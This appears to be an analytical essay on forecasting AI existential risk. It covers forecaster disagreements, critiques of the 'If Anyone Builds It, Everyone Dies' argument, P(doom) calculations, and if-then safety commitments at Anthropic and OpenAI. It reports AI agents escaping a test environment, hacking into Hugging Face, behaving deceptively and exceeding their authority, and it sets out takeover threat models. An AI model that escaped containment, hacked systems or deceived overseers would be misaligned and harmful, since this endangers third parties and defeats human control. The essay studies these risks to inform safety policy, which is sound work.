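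The two groups based their forecasts on different starting assumptions. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim that humanity will go extinct within a few decades would need very strong evidence. Concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

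The groups came much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms from AI over a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

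The rows do not add up exactly because they are medians. Both the kind of harm and the length of time changed here. At the end of the study, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Widening the range of harm while keeping the date at 2100 reduces this to a factor of 4.6, and then extending the date to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, widening the range of harm increases the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the date then reduces it to 10.

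The two camps therefore nearly agree, in part, that AI could do severe harm short of ending civilization. The skeptics' 0.12% also looks less like general confidence in AI, because a person can put the chance of severe harm at 30% and still give a very low estimate for one kind of harm before a particular date.

### Asking experts for warning signs

The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), began with interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewers asked each person to name plausible events, usually in a sequence from less to more alarming, that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of such a sequence. It branches at each event, and each branch ends in a new estimate of the risk.

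The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these forecasts, together with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list for a slower survey. Eleven experts answered random selections from that list. On average, the superforecasters in the survey put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

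The table shows the average value of information of selected questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
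| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be cheap to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.4% | 14.7% |
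| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued some of those questions, but the ones that scored highest for them were about alignment and advanced capabilities. The same event could even move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, experts would raise their estimates by half on average, while superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, probably because they would conclude that no AGI of any kind existed.

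Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from two forecasting websites. But most questions still scored low, and one person's answer can produce a high average. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of things such as money and voting, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That scenario accounts for half of the person's 0.1% estimate. Without this answer, the question's average score would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

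The researchers also asked seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four alarming events: the million deaths, the loss of access, the cheap pathogen and the power-seeking system. By then, two of the seven had raised their estimates roughly fourfold, which brought the average to 0.94%. If all four events happened, the average would rise almost elevenfold, to about 10%. That is still below the 17% the experts gave without assuming any of the events.

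### Whether slow progress is the crux

Most of these skeptics do not base their low estimates mainly on an expectation of slow progress towards human-level AI. In the second study, superforecasters gave AI a 53% chance of matching human intelligence before 2040, and on average they would not change their estimate of extinction if it did. In the first study, better AI coding and new mathematical results left the median skeptic's estimate almost unchanged. Most of the XPT gap also came from differences in the risk that each group assigned once AGI exists.

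Economic growth is no better a candidate, although the groups disagree strongly about it. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But participants were also split on how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect. Those who thought it would lower the risk argued that so much useful AI would have to be under fairly good control. For the typical pair, learning whether such growth will happen would widen the gap by about 5%.

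Speed still matters to skeptics in some forms. The median skeptic's estimate would triple, from 0.1% to 0.3%, if the computing power needed for a leading result fell a hundredfold within a month, which both groups took as a sign of AI improving itself. Steadily doubling revenue from deep learning would raise the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 2.5 on average. The answers of 2045 and 2450 also show a disagreement about speed, though about how soon AI gains power over the world.

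Both camps' estimates can depend heavily on the assumption of slow progress without that assumption explaining why they disagree. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress, so the ratio between the estimates hardly changed, though the gap in percentage points about doubled.

### How much weight the studies can bear

Neither study was large enough to rank its questions reliably. In the second, none of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant. It also does not independently confirm the first, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both, and the researchers drew the second study's experts from the first study's list of candidates.

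The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so it learned little about the many experts with estimates between 1% and 10%. In the second study, every superforecaster surveyed was a skeptic and every expert was concerned. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the groups valued different evidence because of their views on risk, their training or their forecasting skill.

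The 2030 deadline excludes some possible cruxes by design. A skeptic might think AI will become dangerous only in the 2060s, in which case nothing that happens by 2030 can reveal much about how people will handle it. A low estimate also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large increase is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

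A badly worded question can also miss a real crux. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals, but a question about four published demonstrations of this scored zero for the median person in each group. Some participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and one thought the answer would depend entirely on who was judging.

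### Questions with evidence by late 2026

The incidents of 2026 are already relevant to several of the questions, years before their deadlines. The table gives medians for questions from the first study and averages for those from the second.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company reports that its own model was deceptive, by 2030 (one of three ways to answer yes) | 32% | 66% | Probably yes, given OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.1 Astra |
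| Developers disable a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2030 | 5% | 30% | Arguable |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities, by 2030 | 1% | 25% | Partial |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more in 2030 | 5% | 30% | Points to no |
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails, by 2050 | 6% | Not asked | None |

Hacking counts as power-seeking under the second question, and OpenAI stopped using its research model after agents running on it had broken into Hugging Face. Whoever judges the question will have to decide whether a company has "disabled" a model that it may later use again. On the third question, the agents escaped from their test environment and ran code on other people's servers, but this does not show that they could copy themselves, support themselves and resist shutdown. On the fourth, LEAP's superforecasters gave only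 a 2.4% probability to the death of even 10% of humanity, so a median of 5% for extinction is a long way off.

The deception question is the clearest test of whether skeptics update as they said they would. On average, superforecasters expected a yes to multiply their estimate by 3.2, raising it from 0.25% to about 0.8%. The experts expected a factor of only 1.1, raising theirs from 17% to between 18% and 19%. The experts' estimate would then be about 23 times the superforecasters', down from 67 times, although the gap in percentage points would grow slightly. A few people probably pulled the superforecasters' average up to 3.2, since the middle half of their answers to the 2030 questions ranged from no change to a factor of 1.5. The researchers suggested asking the participants again once the questions have answers, and they may be able to do so for this one before 2030.

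## High estimates that rest on a single premise

High estimates can depend on one premise as heavily as low ones do. The concerned group in the 2023 study, for example, would have cut its median from 25% to 2% if researchers had found a theoretical solution to alignment.

### The argument for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for a very high estimate in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, a post on LessWrong, explains that "It" means superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques, then proposes adding "probably" before "dies". The title therefore states a conditional risk, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still give a low overall estimate because they doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon.

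Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes Peter Wildeford's summary of the book. Its case for near certainty comes down to four premises:

- **Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose.** Developers grow these systems without understanding how they work inside, so the goals that emerge will not match human values.
- **Almost any such goals favor taking control.** Resources and self-preservation help with nearly everything, and people are both competitors and a threat.
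- **Developers cannot correct the goals in time.** They get only one chance with a system strong enough to kill everyone.
- **A superintelligence would win.** Chess programs did not stop at the human level, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to surpass people at everything else too.

To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader needs to be about 98.7% confident, on average, in each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones hold. At 80% for each, confidence in the conclusion is only 41%. *The Basic Case for Doom* uses a similar four-step argument. Its author finds every step plausible but gives them probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%.

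### Whether the case needs a sudden jump

Critics have focused on the premise about correction. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Collier argues that this premise requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares give the jump two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. In reply to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said that his arguments do not depend on a jump.

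Max Harms, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Yudkowsky. In the book's fictional takeover, the AI cannot improve itself much until after people have lost control. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, even if experience from earlier spaceflight is useful.

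Collier answered in the comments that the fictional AI develops the ability and desire to escape in a single night. She finds the case "maybe plausible" if there is no radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, but cannot see how it could be certain. She also doubts that a superintelligence would necessarily win. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in such stories would take many slow experiments, however intelligent the AI was. Another commenter replied that the fictional AI only gets better at things it could already do. Collier asked why lessons from earlier systems would not then help developers contain it.

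The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection in a review on X. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025) quotes his complaint that the book skips the period when AI is roughly as capable as people and could help align a slightly stronger system, which could then help with the next. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He asks how anyone can be confident that all this work would be insufficient, even with AI's help and extra time.

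Rob Bensinger, also at the institute, replies with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. However slowly his army grows, people can learn little about what he will do once he is strong enough to stage a coup by testing his loyalty while he is too weak. Bensinger also expects almost no help from AI with alignment, because a system too weak to notice that its goals differ from people's is probably too weak to solve the problem.

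Harms and Bensinger are right that a mistake could be irreversible even if AI improves gradually. But the fact that a mistake would be fatal doesn't make it likely. Most generals strong enough to stage a coup never try, although an AI might not share the values that restrain them. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, one must also assume that what developers learn from weaker systems won't be enough to prevent it. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would be one good reason to believe that. Without such a jump, the argument supports serious concern better than it supports a 95% estimate of catastrophe.

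### How far each estimate moves

Suppose person C puts the risk of catastrophe at 90%, is 95% confident that a sudden jump will happen, and would put the risk at 10% if it didn't. The formula for the overall estimate implies that C must put the risk at about 94.2% if the jump happens. The table compares C with person A, who was 95% confident that dangerous AI would not arrive.

| Confidence in the premise | A's estimate | C's estimate |
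|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 85% | 1.6% | 82% |
| 70% | 3.1% | 69% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 52% |
| Premise fails | 10% | 10% |

If both premises fail, A and C agree, but moderate doubt affects them differently. At 70% confidence in their premises, A's estimate is five times as high as before, whereas C's has fallen by less than a quarter. In percentage points, C's estimate has moved further, falling by 21 points while A's rose by 2.5. The exact counterpart of A would be somebody who gives humanity a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which would also rise fivefold.

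Other people are much less confident of a jump than C. According to Bensinger, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% in 2018 and later said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet about AI and mathematics. He lost the bet. MacAskill's best guess is that automated AI research will produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he puts the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10–20%. With C's conditional risks, a 30% chance of a jump gives an estimate of 35%, and a 10–20% chance gives 18–27%.

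These results depend on putting the risk without a jump at 10%. Bensinger compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. If C agreed with him and put that risk at 85%, dropping the premise would lower C's estimate only from 90% to 85%. Collier and Harms therefore disagree more about how dangerous AI would be without a jump than about whether one will happen.

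### A forum estimate, step by step

Few high estimates come with a probability for every step. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) is an exception. P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability that AI ruins humanity's future. Liam Robins takes his steps from the podcaster Liron Shapira's "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims that people give as reasons not to expect doom. He combines two of the claims and leaves one unquantified.

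His published totals fit the following calculation. The chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and AI then goes far beyond human intelligence is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%. If that happens, there is a 50.49% chance of a hostile superintelligence that nobody has managed to align. It causes doom if people fail to stop it (70%) and it does not spare them (99%), a combined chance of 69.3%. In the other 49.51% of cases, Robins still allows a 20% chance of doom, for example from a permanent dictatorship. Together these give

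0.9405 × (0.5049 × 0.693 + 0.4951 × 0.2) = 42.2%

Robins then averages this 42.2% with the LEAP superforecasters' 0.88% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050, giving their estimate a weight of 60%. The result is 0.4 × 42.2% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.4%.

The table changes one step at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Step | Robins's figure | Result if the step fails | Result if his figure drops by 10 points |
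|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 95% | 0.5% | 15.6% |
| AI goes far beyond human intelligence | 99% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| AI can be a physical threat | 99% | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| Intelligence does not bring moral goodness | 85% | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| AI tries to take over | 75% | 8.1% | 16.2% |
| Nobody solves alignment for superintelligence | 80% | 8.1% | 16.2% |
| People fail to stop a hostile AI | 70% | 4.3% | 15.5% |
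| A hostile AI does not spare people | 99% | 4.3% | 16.1% |
| Doom follows even without a hostile AI | 20% | 13.7% | 15.6% |
| Weight on his own calculation | 40% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

If a step fails outright, the average falls most when that step is the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Only the superforecasters' share of the average then remains. Some of the risk may only be postponed, since AGI that arrives in 2045 could still be dangerous.

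Among the smaller changes, shifting ten points of weight to the superforecasters lowers the estimate by 4.1 points, more than twice the effect of any other step. Robins calls the 60% largely arbitrary and says he could have adjusted his estimate logarithmically. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives 4.9% instead of 17.4%.

Robins's earlier estimate shows the same dependence. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he started from 30.63% and multiplied it by 0.75 for humanity's record of survival, 0.2 for the superforecasters' views and 0.6 for the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. He later revised the result to 3.38%. As a commenter pointed out, these factors would have capped the result at 9% even if he had started from certainty of doom. Applied to his 2026 figure of 42.2%, they would give 3.8%, so under his old method a year of news about AI would have raised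 his estimate by less than half a percentage point.

Robins did become more optimistic about one step. He raised his estimate of the chance that people could stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, because the incidents of 2026 showed that smaller failures can come first and that companies and governments respond to them. The incidents are some evidence against the premise that Collier considers essential, a jump from harmless to lethal AI. Robins considers that idea disproven, which goes too far because warnings from weaker systems do not rule out a later jump.

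The average also combines different outcomes. The superforecasters forecast mass deaths, whereas doom can include a permanent loss of control that most people survive. Wildeford commented on the 2025 post that he gave doom 20–30% but literal extinction less than 5%. *It's Dangerous to Calculate P(doom) Alone, Take This* cautions more generally that such a calculation expresses a person's view and is not evidence for it. The calculation is still useful for finding what the view depends on.

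### Many routes with one shared premise

A pessimist can reply that the danger does not depend on any one chain of events. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 37% chance, the total risk is 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%, and ruling out one route lowers it only to 84%. This kind of high estimate is much less sensitive to an error in one part than one that multiplies a series of premises, as Carlsmith's does.

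Ruling out one route to catastrophe can make another more likely. In Robins's calculation, before he averages it with the superforecasters' figure, hostile AI contributes 32.9 points and doom without hostile AI contributes 9.3. If people solve alignment, the 32.9 points disappear, but the 9.3 rise to 18.8 because that danger applies to more futures. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, likewise divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios, each with its own chance of doom. When one scenario becomes impossible, its probability must go to the others, some of which may be just as bad.

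But both of Robins's routes require AI far more capable than people. If the five routes in the example also require it, the total cannot exceed the probability that such AI arrives. A pessimist who gives its arrival a 50% chance has to lower the total from 90% to 45%.

Harms quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that there might be one superhuman AI or thousands, and that these futures "all lead to the same place". Their case therefore doesn't depend on how many AI systems there are, but every version still requires the premises about goals, correction and victory.

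*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the common view that everything depends on alignment and argues for preparing for a wider range of challenges. Many of these challenges would still come from AI that can replace human researchers, which the paper expects to make technology advance very rapidly. Some routes to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an escalating war, need less capable AI. These routes alone probably cannot support a very high estimate, since LEAP's experts gave only a 2% risk by 2100 when they assumed slow progress until 2030.

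### Which side has to prove its case

Bensinger puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. He lists several premises behind MacAskill's optimism and thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them are true. He writes that nobody would let their family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. By that standard, even many low estimates are too high. An airline with person A's risk of 0.6% would lose about one flight in 170. It is reasonable, as a general principle, to require people who impose a danger on everyone else to show that it is small.

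MacAskill replies that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a worldwide halt because they think nothing else would make a real difference, and that conclusion depends on their much stronger claim. A halt also carries risks, since others could catch up if it stopped only the leading companies. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, MacAskill also worries that people persuaded by the book might neglect easier measures, or centralize AI development so much that a small group could seize power.

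Vasco Grilo, commenting on Robins's 2025 post, gave another argument for putting the burden of proof on pessimists. He noted that past deaths from wars and epidemics suggest that extinction is orders of magnitude less likely than losing 10% of humanity in a year, and asked why AI, which would probably kill people through the same means, should be so different. Pessimists answer that no earlier war or epidemic involved an opponent more intelligent than people. That difference is relevant, but the answer still depends on the premise that such an opponent will exist.

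Neither high nor low estimates should be accepted by default. Robins suggested in 2025 that anyone whose estimate is below 1% or above 99% is overconfident. This rule treats both sides alike, but it is too strict in general, because good evidence can justify a probability far below 1%, as it does for most asteroids' chances of hitting Earth.

The burden of proof for a precaution should depend on what it costs and who bears the risk without it. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents costs little enough that A's 0.6% estimate could justify it. A worldwide halt would cost far more, so its supporters also have to show that cheaper measures would leave too much risk.

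## Warning signs and commitments to act if the assumption fails

A worldwide halt is a demanding precaution partly because it would burden everyone even if the danger never came. An if-then commitment postpones most of that burden. A company or government promises to take a specific action if a specific warning sign appears, and until then it does little more than watch for the sign. Someone whose low estimate relies on a defeater can plan the same way, by writing down what would show that the defeater is failing and what people should then do.

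### Signs for five assumptions

The first threshold in the table comes from Anthropic's safety policy. The other four are illustrative.

| Assumption | Sign | Threshold | Action | Latest reading (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024 | Twice as fast | Protect models from theft by states, log all AI research inside the company, and limit AI's role in building its successors | Anthropic decided on November 10 that it had met this threshold |
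| Slow diffusion | Share of US firms using AI | A rise of 10 points in a year | Require tests before AI takes on critical work, and help hospitals and utilities adopt defenses | 18% to 22% in eight months, or 6 points a year |
| Adaptive institutions | Time from a company's first report of a top-level danger to binding national rules | 12 months | Governments use emergency powers, and companies keep the most dangerous functions restricted | The clock started on September 1; in November, US federal legislation was still at the proposal stage |
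| Alignment by default | How often a new model exceeds its authority, compared with its predecessor | Any clear increase | Withhold the model until developers find the cause | Mixed: GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor |
| Learning from failures | Time a company takes to recognize a serious incident | 7 days | Suspend similar tests until monitoring catches a staged repeat | Nine days to about seven months |

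Anthropic based its decision on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock-market filing in which the company cited "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders will find a forecast harder to check than a test result.

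The Census figure on US firms is the most reassuring indicator, but it would stay low even if AI companies automated their own research, so anyone who relies on slow diffusion should also watch the pace of AI progress. As for institutions, LEAP's experts gave only even odds that a major government will restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the better alignment result. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face breach, so the result shows that the company reduced a failure it already knew about.

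### Whether there is enough time

A sign helps only if people can respond before the harm:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the sign to serious harm

The time available to act is measured from when the warning sign first exists, even if nobody has noticed it. If capability doubles every *h* months, and serious harm becomes possible at *k* times the capability that produces the sign, that time is *h*·log₂*k* months.

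Suppose that capability doubles every four months, as recent estimates of time horizons suggest, and that a company sets its warning sign at a quarter of the dangerous level. Capability would reach the dangerous level two doublings, or eight months, after it passes the warning sign. The company tests every three months, so it may take that long to detect the sign. It then needs two months to decide what the result means and four months to build safeguards. The safeguards could therefore be ready nine months after the sign is passed, a month after capability reaches the dangerous level.

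| Case | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 months | 8 months |
| The company tests every month | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 months | 8 months |
| The company builds the safeguards in advance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 months | 8 months |
| The company sets the sign at an eighth of the dangerous level | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 months | 12 months |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 months | 4 months |

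The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on slow progress, because the development that triggers the warning sign also halves the time available to respond. Even with monthly tests and ready-made safeguards, a response would then take the full four months available.

A company could plausibly decide within two months. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber capability about a month after it began to suspect so. A new law takes far longer (the EU's AI Act took more than five years), so a government that wants to meet the condition has to pass the law before the warning sign appears, so that it only needs to be triggered later.

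*k* is the least certain number in the calculation because nobody knows how far today's models are from the dangerous level. Companies have struggled with a simpler version of this problem. After the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

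### The origin of if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the policies behind these commitments, and the first companies adopted them late that year. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the general idea. A developer names a "tripwire", a capability that would make a model dangerous without further safeguards, and promises to have those safeguards in place before releasing a model with that capability. If it can't, it promises to delay release or stop development.

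His main example is a model that could talk a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer must then make sure that determined users cannot get such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model.

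Nobody can test this directly without making a weapon. Researchers could instead have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of biology questions. A model that failed them probably couldn't replace an expert, but one that passed might not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore recommended that developers leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire.

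He thought the approach could appeal to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expect it much later or never would face little expense beyond the tests. He also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and hoped regulation could follow in about two years.

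Companies took up the idea. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks, and 16 companies had promised to write similar ones. Some governments have since required such frameworks by law.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological weapons, and to activate stricter protections in May 2025, before it was sure that its models needed them.

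In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. For instance, a RAND report had described the strongest level of security against theft by states as "currently not possible".

Competition was also a reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company weakened no existing safeguard and added regular reports on overall risk.

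The argument about competition is reasonable but doesn't fully justify the change. Karnofsky's paper had suggested an "escape clause" that would release a company from its promise if a rival without such a promise came close to building more capable models. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before such a clause would have applied. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the original pledge as conditional on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, supported the change.

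When Anthropic decided in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, its new policy called for ambitious security projects, complete logs of AI development, more thorough alignment tests and an outside review of its risk report, but did not require a pause. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one of the planned measures, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target.

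Anthropic also chose to postpone training its next flagship model by six weeks, until January 2027, and may wait longer if its safety work is not ready, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Six weeks is about a third of the current doubling time. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between generations of models. In the original example above, one such pause between the sign and the harm would satisfy the timing condition, provided every leading developer observed it.

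### OpenAI releases a model at its Critical level

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

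OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. In the preceding weeks, it had paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28. It released Astra on September 3, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

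This is the better example of an if-then commitment working. OpenAI recognized the warning sign before release, accepted some delay, and strengthened its protections. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because attackers can try again. If ten attempts were independent and nothing else stopped them, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59%. OpenAI therefore adds filters and monitors accounts for suspicious activity.

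Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after announcing that the model had reached the highest level. Whether that was the right decision depends on how well the safeguards hold up against real attackers.

### Moving thresholds and ambiguous signs

Companies can change a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and its threshold for novel weapons in May. In August, OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models neared the top level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some revisions are sensible. Anthropic's original wording could have meant either that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the pace of AI progress, and the April version specifies the pace. But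 a company under commercial pressure can also find good reasons for a change that suits it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, argues that someone writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behavior, and that AI has since shown it. The post proposes that companies act as though they had made that commitment. This is a poor basis for policy because nobody made the commitment, and people in 2020 might have written it in many different ways. But the example gives skeptics a good reason to record and date their own thresholds now, before they know the results.

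Warning signs are also often unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had become available by the time the trial ended.

Even a fairly good sign would often give a false alarm to somebody who is confident in a defeater. Suppose that a sign appears 80% of the time if slow progress is failing and 10% of the time if it isn't. Person A gives failure a 5% chance beforehand. After seeing the sign, A should put it at

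0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%

After the first warning sign, A's estimate of catastrophe rises from about 0.6% to 3%, although there is still a 70% chance that the alarm is false. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the probability that the assumption has failed to 77%. It therefore makes sense to take less demanding steps after the first sign, such as more frequent tests and tighter security, and to keep the more demanding ones for the second, although waiting for it uses up time.

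### Companies that judge themselves

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide whether a model is dangerous work for the company that wants to sell it. A group of OpenAI leaders oversees its framework. Anthropic has gone somewhat further since April 2026, when a trust that helps govern the company gained the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

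*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Embedded evaluators would help detect warning signs sooner and make them harder to ignore. But they would not settle what should happen next unless someone outside the company also had the power to delay a release.

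### When the sign comes too late

Some harms may occur before the sign that was meant to warn of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven weeks before OpenAI first classified a model as Critical, and Astra was not involved. The damage was small, but a threshold reached only after a real attack on another company leaves little room for error. If Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure could be irreversible, a warning sign based on harm would come too late to help, and even a capability test would need a very wide safety margin.

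Karnofsky acknowledged that his framework may never be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and close. He also wrote that if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready to contain them. Both points are strong reasons not to rely on a warning sign alone.

### Resilience without a trigger

Resilience measures reduce the damage whether or not the assumption holds. Examples are screening synthetic DNA orders, repairing flaws in widely used software and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. These measures don't require agreement on whether a threshold has been reached. They also suit harms that build up through many small incidents, which Karnofsky considers a poor fit for if-then commitments.

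Suppose an if-then plan has a 50% chance of working in time and, if it works, cuts person A's risk after the defeater fails from 10% to 2%. The average risk after failure is then 6%, and A's overall estimate falls from 0.595% to 0.395%. Resilience that cuts every risk by a quarter would instead lower the estimate to 0.446%. In this example, the if-then plan lowers the estimate more than resilience does if its chance of working is above 37%. Using both lowers the estimate to about 0.3%.

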